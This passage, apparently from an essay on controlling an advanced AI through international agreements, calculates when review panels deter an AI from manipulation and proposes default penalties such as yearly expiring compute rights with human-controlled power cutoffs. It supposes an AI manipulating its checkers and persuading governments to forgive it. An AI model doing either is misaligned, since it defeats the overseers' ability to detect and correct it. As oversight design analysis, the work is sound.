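which is negative when p is above 20%. Suppose the panels would find proof 30% of the time if no shared cause had compromised them, and never if one had. With a 10% chance of a shared cause, the chance of exposure is 27%, and manipulation doesn't pay. With a 50% chance of one, it is 15%, and manipulation does pay. So the country doesn't need perfectly independent checkers, but it does need the chance of a shared cause to be fairly low, and it has to estimate that chance without relying on the AI.

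Deterrence also fails if the AI can persuade people not to impose the penalty. A government that had trusted it for twenty years might forgive it despite a damning report. The agreement could guard against this by making the penalty the default. For example, the AI's right to most of its computing time could expire every year unless panels in three countries each voted to renew it, with equipment under human control cutting the power if they did not. The AI would then have to persuade all three panels to avoid the penalty. But one stubborn or mistaken panel could also penalize an honest AI, so the AI would probably ask for a right of appeal, and the parties would have to decide who could be trusted to hear it.
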